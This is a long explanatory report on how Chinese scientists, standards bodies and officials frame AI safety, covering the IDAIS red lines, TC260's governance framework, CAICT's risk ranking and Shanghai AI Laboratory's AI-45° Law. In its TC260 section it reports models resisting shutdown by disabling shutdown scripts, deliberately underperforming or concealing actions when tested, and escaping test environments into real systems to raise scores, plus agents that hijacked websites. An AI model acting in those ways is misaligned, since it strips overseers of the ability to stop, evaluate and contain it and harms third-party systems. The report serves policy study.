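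Huang Tiejun also signed the pause letter, but has since argued for speeding up work on defences rather than slowing work on capabilities. In a 2015 article described by Logogram, Huang hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and admitted that nobody knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a reasonable Western counterpart, having told the Senate in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten all of humanity. Both lead organisations that build the technology they warn about, and have reason to hope that better protection will make a halt unnecessary.

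Zhou Bowen, who spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, treats safety mainly as an engineering problem. Zhou wants developers to "make safe AI" from the start instead of repairing it afterwards, and thinks safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Logogram likens part of Zhou's framework, in which a model keeps revising its understanding of human values, to Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want. Russell is much stricter about what happens if the engineering fails, and said in 2023 that developers who can't show that their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

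In 2022 Zhang Bo said that people had already lost control of machines. Researchers had expected this only when robots approached human intelligence, Zhang said, but it had happened "while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang was referring to neural networks that fail in ways nobody can explain or prevent. At that time Zhang was concerned about biased algorithms and fraud using faked videos, and dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons. Western specialists in AI ethics such as Margaret Mitchell also focus on present harms, although Zhang has also warned of catastrophe if machines surpass human intelligence.

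Zhang hopes that a new generation of AI, combining explicit knowledge with learning from data, will be easier to control. If so, the technical trade-off between innovation and safety would shrink, because the same invention would serve both. Some Chinese scientists now make a commercial version of this argument. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026) reports on a forum in Shanghai where experts expected reliability to become a key factor in global competition. It also quotes the chief scientist of an AI safety company, who has a commercial interest in this view.

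Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and the best-known Western sceptic about existential risk, doubts that today's main approach will produce human-level intelligence. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise (2024), translates a March 2024 panel discussion in Beijing at which Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, was asked about LeCun's view. He said that people who expected the approach to stall were not real practitioners. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, agreed only in part, and said that large models might be unable to reproduce some aspects of human intelligence. Models have advanced greatly since then, which has strengthened Zhang Hongjiang's position.

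Chinese scientists who reject existential risk outright are harder to name, partly because English-language collections of quotations focus on those who are alarmed. But in Zeng and Sun's survey, 17 of the 61 honoured experts who answered saw no such risk.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The signatories of the joint statement wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross these lines before deploying them, and also during training for the most advanced models.

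The second dialogue met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and decided where the red lines should be. As summarised on the organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists proposed to prohibit the development of AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- deceive their creators
- enable people to build weapons of mass destruction
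- conduct cyberattacks

Weapons and cyberattacks are mainly misuse risks, while the other items on the list describe ways of losing control of AI. Western safety researchers discuss these two dangers most. The list omits content security, though prominent Chinese scientists and company leaders signed it. The next day the group presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Lee Kai-Fu of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a notice on the website of FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the list.

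Read literally, these red lines prohibit abilities, whether or not anyone uses them. A model that can find security holes for a defender can often find them for an attacker, so a company that complied would have to remove or withhold something customers want to buy. If only one country enforced the prohibition, its companies would lose business to foreign ones, so the trade-off is national as well as technical and commercial.

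In Venice in September 2024, the participants turned to enforcement. They called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country would benefit from it whoever paid for it. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes their plan for national safety authorities to agree on emergency preparations and require developers to register their models. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, also suggests making market access conditional on meeting global standards. A company that cut corners would then lose customers abroad instead of gaining them. Futurism complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

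The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with deception. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Sixteen months earlier, the Beijing group had said that no system should be able to deceive its creators. The Shanghai signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the checking. They also called for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after a model's release, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

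Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth meeting, where the emphasis moved to misuse. The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges to come. A Chinese notice from Tsinghua University gives the meeting dates as 17 to 19 April 2026, so the cyberattack forecast can be checked in spring 2027.

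The change of subject may have made official agreement easier. The Chinese and US governments can both imagine criminals attacking a power station without accepting a theory about what a superintelligence would want. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, made a similar argument when they urged the two governments to reach a common understanding of the harms before negotiating specific measures.

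### Research agendas, a scientific report and a proposed prohibition

Scientists can agree on research priorities even when they disagree about what to prohibit. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. It aimed to identify areas of technical safety research that people broadly agree are valuable, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

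The 2025 text divided the work into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out what a system can do and what harm might follow, for example by testing whether it can help a novice make a weapon. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result. Control covers what happens after deployment, such as monitoring a system and intervening when it misbehaves. The areas are meant to back each other up, so that monitoring, for example, might catch a fault that the tests missed.

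*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because prevention alone had not stopped a growing number of incidents. Societal resilience includes faster repair of software that hospitals or power companies depend on, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The new edition followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Five of the 14 steering committee members, including Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou, work for Chinese organisations.

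The 2026 edition also argued that all parties benefit from agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what they learn, "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It added that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were holding back their adoption, so progress on safety would also help innovation.

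This is plausible for a test that detects when a model is hiding its abilities, since every developer could use it without becoming a stronger competitor. It is less plausible when the research reveals how a company's best model works. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Siddiqui's co-authors, said in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that people in industry might fear revealing something about their own capabilities when they discuss safety. The Singapore contributors also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If companies still don't use these methods, something besides a lack of knowledge is stopping them, probably the time or money required.

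Chinese scientists, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also took part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments. China Daily noted that the report highlights China's official risk framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, so Chinese readers could see it as recognition of their country's efforts as well as a warning. Another joint text, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, lists Zeng, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, BAAI and CAICT among its contributors.

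A 2025 open letter, supported by some of the pioneers of AI, went much further than these reports and called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. China Daily introduced its interview with Zeng by referring to this letter, and the interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own, but the state press would hardly have printed the interview if calling for slower development of superintelligence were off limits in China.

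Chinese scientists' priorities can look quite different when they write without foreign colleagues. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a statement on AI governance in which their most pressing concern was that another country would shut Chinese researchers out. Weeks earlier, several Chinese scientific organisations had turned away from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of US sanctions. CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* reports that the societies supported safe and responsible use of AI but strongly opposed "technological hegemony" and "academic barriers".

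### How much to spend on safety

Several scientists and executives have proposed that a minimum share of resources go to safety. A number is useful because people can agree that safety matters without saying how much capability work they would give up for it.

| Who proposed it | Date | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the first International Dialogue | October 2023 | One third of AI research and development |
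| Lee Kai-Fu | November 2023 | At least one fifth of researchers |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | November 2023 | 10% of capital |
| Zhang Hongjiang | March 2024 | 10% or 15%, by analogy with nuclear research and development |

Wasil and Durgin quote the first proposal from the joint statement. The signatories also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The November figures come from Sixth Tone, and the last from Bit Wise.

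Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang Hongjiang both signed the call to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety, and each later named a smaller percentage. Zhang Ya-Qin's figure can be consistent with the joint one because it is 10 percent of a company's capital, not of its research budget. A company with $1 billion in capital and a research budget of $300 million would spend $100 million on safety under either rule. Zhang Hongjiang's figure is harder to reconcile with the joint one. After hearing at a closed meeting that 95 percent of research and development spending on equipment for nuclear power plants goes into safety, Zhang Hongjiang asked whether AI shouldn't invest 10 or 15 percent, since it might also lead to human extinction. That is less than half of what the joint statement demanded, which suggests that signatories may accept a stronger text than they would write themselves.

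Lee's proposal is based on headcount, so it would cost less than it sounds if companies spend most of their money on computing power. A company with 100 researchers could assign 20 of them to safety and give them very little computing power. A Chinese company might also count its content security staff towards a target for *anquan* unless the rule excluded them.

A minimum share of research spending for safety makes more sense as a common rule than as one company's choice. Suppose two rivals each spend $300 million on research, including $15 million on safety. If one raised its safety share to one third, its capability budget would drop from $285 million to $200 million while its rival's stayed the same. If both did, neither would gain on the other, though both might progress more slowly. The commercial trade-off between the two companies would largely disappear, but a national trade-off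 would remain if companies abroad ignored the rule.

### What a signature is worth

The published lists of signatories to the statements from the dialogues' first four meetings contain 106 signatures from only 58 people, about 25 of whom work in mainland China. Yao is the only mainland-based signatory on all four lists. Neither Zhang Bo, a leading advocate of attention to present-day failures, nor LeCun, the most prominent sceptic, is on any of them.

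Senior people from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, which all develop models, signed at least one statement, as did the chief executive of RealAI. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed two. No signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, or with the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a wider range of contributors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. It also requires much less of them, because it sets research priorities, forbids nothing, and states that contributors speak only for themselves. Company employees may find it easier to sign a list of research topics than a prohibition that could apply to their employer's next model.

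A leader's signature is also a poor guide to how seriously an institution takes safety. Three leaders of BAAI, including Huang, signed the Beijing red lines, but BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not on any of the first four lists, although two scientists from Zhou's laboratory signed in Shanghai. Logogram credits the laboratory with one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers.

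Competition can also continue unchanged when researchers sign safety statements. Li Hang of ByteDance signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. On the panel later that month, Li described watching OpenAI's video generator Sora overtake ByteDance's own system. Li's first feeling had been that "we needed to do things quickly because the competition is very fierce now". Wanting a limit on dangerous systems is compatible with wanting a faster video generator, but the remark shows how strong the commercial pressure was on someone who had just called for restraint.

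One company did act soon after its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines. About two months later, Zhipu joined the international safety pledges that companies made in Seoul. The timing alone does not establish why. The dialogue may have encouraged Zhipu to join, or the company may have wanted foreign customers to trust it.

Some doubt whether such statements reflect any real concern in China. Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told Congress in 2025 of a "suspicion" that China had no parallel conversation about the risks. The forum post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, written when Baidu's chatbot was new, dismissed a Chinese AI guideline as public relations that nobody in China was discussing. Speeches to Chinese audiences, papers going back to 2015 and the 2021 survey rebut the broad claim that China has no real discussion of the risks. Logogram makes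 a narrower criticism that is harder to rebut, which is that some Chinese experts may speak about AI safety largely to join a global class of farsighted technologists. Logogram thinks this is more likely when their interest is recent and has little substance. The same motive could easily affect Western scientists.

Though the group is small, a few well-placed people in China have already turned their shared concern into an institution, CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues' study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to worries among a small number of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. CnAISDA's leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, who have all signed statements at the dialogues. MacCarthy and Schonander write that unofficial meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua, which began in 2019, helped prepare the first government talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024.

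Chinese leaders have also begun to sound more like the scientists. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Advisers such as Xue may have contributed to this change, and the models' growing abilities may have too. Western signatories had no comparable success with the American government in early 2025. Bengio had testified to the Senate and helped to found the dialogues, but Siddiqui and colleagues observed that the new Trump administration was avoiding the word "safety".

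## China's official risk framework and its Western counterparts

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned loss of control in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, almost two years before Xi spoke about it in July 2026. The committee has revised the framework every September since. Publishing a list of risks is easy, though, so it also matters which risks come with legal duties and which ones powerful officials prioritize.

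### Three versions in three years

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024 with the stated aim of building consensus among governments, companies, researchers and individuals. A summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, mentions flaws in the technology, such as bias and poor explainability, and dangers from its use. The framework treated loss of control as a distant prospect. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* nevertheless called the framework's treatment of frontier risks substantial.

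Version 2.0 of TC260's framework, released on 15 September 2025, divided the risks more finely and added principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Its passage on loss of control now included a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI system's intelligence, after which the system might gather resources and seek power. TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. A speaker on ChinaTalk was more cautious, saying that the government was considering AI safety but had not settled on a position.

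The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), dates from 14 September 2026 and sorts risks into three groups: flaws in the technology itself, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. Its list of model flaws begins with hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, attacks that trick a model with malicious instructions, and behaviour that departs from what people expect. On the last of these, TC260 warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task, and may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

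In 2024 TC260 wrote about what future AI might do, but Version 3.0 has a boxed passage on what models have reportedly already done. Some refused users' instructions to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed their actions to get a more favourable result. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. This last behaviour fits the incident in National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, in which AI agents escaped a developer's test environment and attacked other systems to pass a test.

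TC260 also writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the latest Chinese framework recognises biological risks from AI.

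TC260 grades a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, not by its place in the list. The same flaw could therefore rate low in a poetry app and high in a power station. Agents and robots now have their own headings. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained this change in a state television interview republished by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that what agents do in virtual space can now affect the physical world.

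In its discussion of supply chains, TC260 complains that certain countries use export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. This would look out of place in most Western safety documents, and a Western engineer would probably call it a trade dispute, but the term *anquan* easily covers it.

### What the framework requires

The framework doesn't bind anyone directly. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, called version 1.0 non-binding guidance, and version 3.0 has the same status. Wen described it as a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, and also expected companies that follow it to gain consumers' trust. If so, compliance could pay for itself, though Wen gave no figures.

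In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 calls innovation its first priority and preventing risk its starting point and goal. It recommends "sandboxes", controlled settings where regulators let companies make and correct mistakes with new technology. This approach should keep the burden on innovation low. But TC260 also demands prompt action against threats to the public, national security or human survival, and does not explain in these principles how much delay a given danger would justify.

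In China, AI developers' binding duties come mainly from content rules and the requirement to register models before release. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but, according to AI Safety in China, gave developers no new obligations. Rules for agents are becoming stricter. A Reuters article in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes a policy that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also started drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI head Brian Tse said would be the first in the world.

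Some of the tests such rules would depend on do not yet exist. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator's technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators make spot checks.

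### The European code and a Californian law

The closest EU text is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these developers must identify, assess and reduce such risks throughout a model's life and report on them. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act.

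In the United States, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on both SB 53 and the European code to outline what a company's safety framework should contain.

| Risk | TC260, version 3.0 | EU code | California's SB 53 |
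|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A governing principle and a possible wider effect of AI | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | A catastrophic risk if a model that evades control causes mass harm |
| Deception of evaluators or developers | A model flaw, with reported cases | Tests must guard against models that hide their abilities | Developers must report serious deception that undermines their controls |
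| Cyberattacks | Attacks by people using AI and by agents acting alone | One of the four | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Biological weapons | Included, according to Lee | One of the four, together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help from a model in making or releasing a weapon |
| Self-improving systems | A warning in the preface | A possible source of loss of control | No separate category |
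| Harmful content | Illegal output and unsuitable training data | Large-scale manipulation, the last of the four | No category |
| Legal force | Guidance | A voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | State law |

All three texts deal with loss of control, deception, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They differ more in which other risks they cover. SB 53 applies only to risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. TC260's framework also covers inaccurate personal information and robots that misjudge their surroundings. Extreme risks take up a smaller share of the Chinese text partly because it covers many more risks, so that smaller share is poor evidence of Chinese priorities.

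The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American federal standards agency, is a fairer comparison for breadth. According to National Law Review, it treats the ability to shut down or modify a system as a practical safety measure and calls on organisations to define who oversees their AI. It is also voluntary, and in that respect the American federal government and TC260 have chosen similar instruments, while California has gone further than either.

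According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the European code also requires signatories to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Applying this honestly could mean holding back a profitable model, though a company might avoid that loss by defining "acceptable" loosely.

### How Chinese institutions rank the risks

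A 58-page report by the think tank CAICT, published on 24 November 2025, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. ChinAI lists the affiliations of the report's four authors, which include CAICT and the Ministry of Public Security, and notes that the report counts lapses in a model's alignment with human values among "unknown risks".

CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. As Concordia AI describes the scheme, CAICT gave high priority to severe, likely risks that current systems already pose. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are likely but do limited harm. Loss of control over AGI and AGI becoming self-aware would be extremely severe, but CAICT thought both were unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical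 preparation.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can give a different order from CAICT's. Suppose a data leak would cost $10 million and has a 90 percent chance of happening this year, while a loss of control would cost $100 billion and has a 0.1 percent chance. The expected losses are $9 million for the leak and $100 million for the loss of control, which is about eleven times as much. CAICT's order makes more sense as a guide to where regulators can act usefully now, since it is hard to write rules for a technology that does not exist yet. But research into controlling such a technology may take years, and using a ranking based on near-term likelihood would tend to delay its start.

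CAICT's reason has also weakened since it wrote the report. Less than ten months later, TC260 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts and broken into real systems. These cases make it harder to treat loss of control as a problem for later technology, although none of them involved an AI that nobody could stop.

The study gave more weight to cyberattacks and supported this with tests. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7 percent of the time.

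The report did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. Three days later, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its section on biology did not mention AI. Concordia AI suspects that the government singled out chemistry to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted. Omission from one document is therefore weak evidence that Chinese officials think a danger is unimportant.

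Also in November 2025, the World Internet Conference released the framework that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led, with contributions from around 40 experts. Their priorities resembled those of the scientists' dialogues. They wrote that AI threatened strategic stability, international security "and even human survival", and that humans could lose control of AI as it approached superintelligence. They proposed putting the United Nations at the centre of safety evaluation and early warning, and allowing countries to suspend dangerous experiments and halt model deployments in an emergency.

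The Cyberspace Administration of China organises the conference, so the report may influence the main AI regulator. However, official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not the top political leadership, were still driving this discussion.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting China's State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems in extreme cases, under strict conditions. This would put safety ahead of innovation when human survival was at stake. Zhou admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

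Chinese policy researchers disagree about how urgent extreme risks are, but their institutions seem to differ from foreign ones in what they test. CAICT observed that foreign safety evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

### The state security minister's list

On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration manages. Chen heads China's civilian intelligence service. A Chinese news summary, 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives Chen's six risks in this order:

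1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten political security.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier, and endangers China's critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users leak them to foreign products.
4. Countries with an advantage in AI use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, biased data and automated decisions disrupt the governance of society.
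6. AI changes warfare and becomes a central part of the battlefield.

Loss of control over AI itself is not among the six. Chen named two American models under cyberattacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* noted that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

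Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing AI development. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the essay, published before talks with the United States, as a warning that China would not compromise data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* reports this interpretation, which seems plausible because Chen named American products.

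An intelligence chief in any country would probably start with foreign enemies, so the essay is better evidence of the ministry's priorities than of the whole government's. The ministry also pays attention to AI that acts on its own. Four days after the essay, it publicised a case in which AI "hijacked" websites and secretly set up an "underground forum", according to 中新网's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026).

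### Safety against speed, or control against speed

Lee treats Chen's essay as the clearest evidence that the two countries are having different debates. Lee argues that Americans weigh safety against speed. They ask how fast the most capable models should advance compared with our ability to test and secure them, and whether a model might escape human oversight. The dominant Chinese debate is about control versus speed, and the immediate worry is that the spread of AI will weaken the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order.

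"Speed" also means different things in the two debates. American speed is mostly about building better models, while Chinese industrial policy puts exceptional weight on getting people to use them. Under its "AI+" plan, the Chinese government wants adoption of AI agents and newer smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee places the State Security Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the side of control, and the economic planning and industry ministries on the side of speed. Lee admits the division is imperfect, since the industry ministry helped issue content labelling rules and the Cyberspace Administration supervises TC260.

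China's legal rules give Lee's argument considerable support. Developers must comply with detailed content requirements, whereas TC260's warning about models that deceive evaluators is only guidance. Lee adds that a politically sensitive answer can endanger a Chinese company's future business, which makes a distant catastrophe hard to prioritise. A company with spare engineers would probably assign them to content security first.

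The text of version 3.0 fits Lee's argument less well. Lee says the American debate is about the model, including what it might do and whether it could escape oversight. TC260's framework raises the same concerns in its passage on hidden abilities, disabled shutdown scripts and escapes from test environments. The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting, so China's main censor is also sponsoring work on the dangers Lee associates with Americans. The framework is compatible with Lee's narrower claim, which accepts that loss of control has a place in Chinese policy but holds that the people who work on it have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

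Political control and safety also partly overlap. An agent that disables its shutdown script has escaped the Party's control as well as its developer's, so even an official who cares only about political control has a reason to want it fixed. But content security does little to prevent misuse. Lee raises the related point that Xi's call for "human control" does not specify who would have that control.

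Chinese officials deny that controlling AI has to slow it down. In his July speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Xinhua commentary *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) added that making AI safe and controllable was not meant to shackle its development. Whether they are right depends on whether speed means releasing new models or adopting AI. A three-month delay to a new frontier model would do little to slow the spread of models already on sale. Requiring a person to approve an agent's important decisions could slow adoption directly, because much of an agent's appeal is that it works unattended. But businesses may refuse to use agents they can't trust or stop, in which case the rule would help adoption.

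Others think Chinese and Western usage is converging. A researcher told China Media Project that Chinese leaders no longer treated AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion, based partly on the 2024 Party document that placed AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety. Tse said in The Standard that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and rank them. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. But China Media Project's own *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) maintains that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

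The dangers that Chinese officials name in the framework now include most of those in the European code. The order of priorities has converged much less, at least in Chen's essay and CAICT's study. Public silence is also a poor guide to what Chinese people would choose. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the debate in China is quiet because of control, not consent. Some objections to fast development, or to political control of AI, may therefore never be published.

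The compulsory standard for agents will be a good test of Lee's argument. If it requires developers to prove that people can interrupt an agent and that the agent does not deceive its testers, Chinese law will cover a central concern of the American safety debate. If the binding clauses deal mainly with data and forbidden content, Lee's description will look more accurate.

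## Shanghai AI Laboratory's claim that safety and capability can advance together

Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing models for deception and hidden abilities before TC260 described such behaviour in its latest framework. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and appointed the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, to chair it. Zhou also co-wrote the laboratory's theory about how safety and capability should relate, so the theory may come to influence national standards.

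### The AI-45° Law

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain the theory with a graph. The horizontal axis represents an AI system's capability and the vertical axis its safety. If both improve at the same rate, the system moves along a 45-degree line. Systems whose safety has not kept up with their capability fall below the line, and the authors expect catastrophe at the far lower right.

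Despite its name, the law prescribes how AI should develop rather than describing how it does. Under it, capability and safety "should ideally progress in parallel", with some room to deviate. Yang and colleagues think safety lags far behind in practice, and they call the result "crippled AI". Evidence that models are becoming more dangerous therefore doesn't refute the law, just as speeding doesn't refute a speed limit. A better objection would be that developers can't follow the law, or could follow it only by giving up a lot of capability.

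A developer could stay exactly on the line and still give up some capability for safety. Suppose a company raises both capability and safety by 10 points in a year, but would have raised capability by 14 points if its safety staff had worked on capability instead. The two have advanced together, but capability is four points lower than it would have been. The law is compatible with a technical trade-off, although people who cite it sometimes sound as if it ruled one out.

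The angle also depends on the units. A model might improve from 60 to 70 percent both on a coding test and in the share of harmful requests it refuses. Those gains would plot as a 45-degree line even though there is no reason to consider them equal, and a harder coding test would change the slope. The law makes more sense as a demand that developers plan safety work alongside capability work than as something to measure.

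Yang and colleagues accept that some safety measures have a cost. They write that guardrails added after a model is built often make it less flexible and less usable. Their solution is to build safety in, and they divide the necessary research into three layers, modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation":

- "Approximate alignment" means training a model on examples that reflect human values and removing the influence of harmful or private data.
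- The "intervenable" layer would let people check each step of a model's reasoning and correct it while the model is working.
- The "reflectable" layer would have the model examine its own decisions, including what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2024 paper describes OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as a basic example of the reflectable layer because it checked its answers against safety policies as it reasoned. This is the most favourable case for the law, since reasoning both improved the model's capability and gave it a chance to catch its own mistakes. Later tests of reasoning models have been less encouraging.

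### Yellow lines and red lines

Yang and colleagues took their red lines from the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and added an earlier "yellow line" to warn that a system is approaching a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI then developed the idea into a risk management framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies version 1.0, in which a red line marks an intolerable outcome and a yellow line marks a specific scenario that could lead to it. To find these scenarios, evaluators consider where people use the model, where the threat comes from, and which abilities would make the harm possible. The two organizations published version 2.0 in July 2026, according to the bibliography of *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

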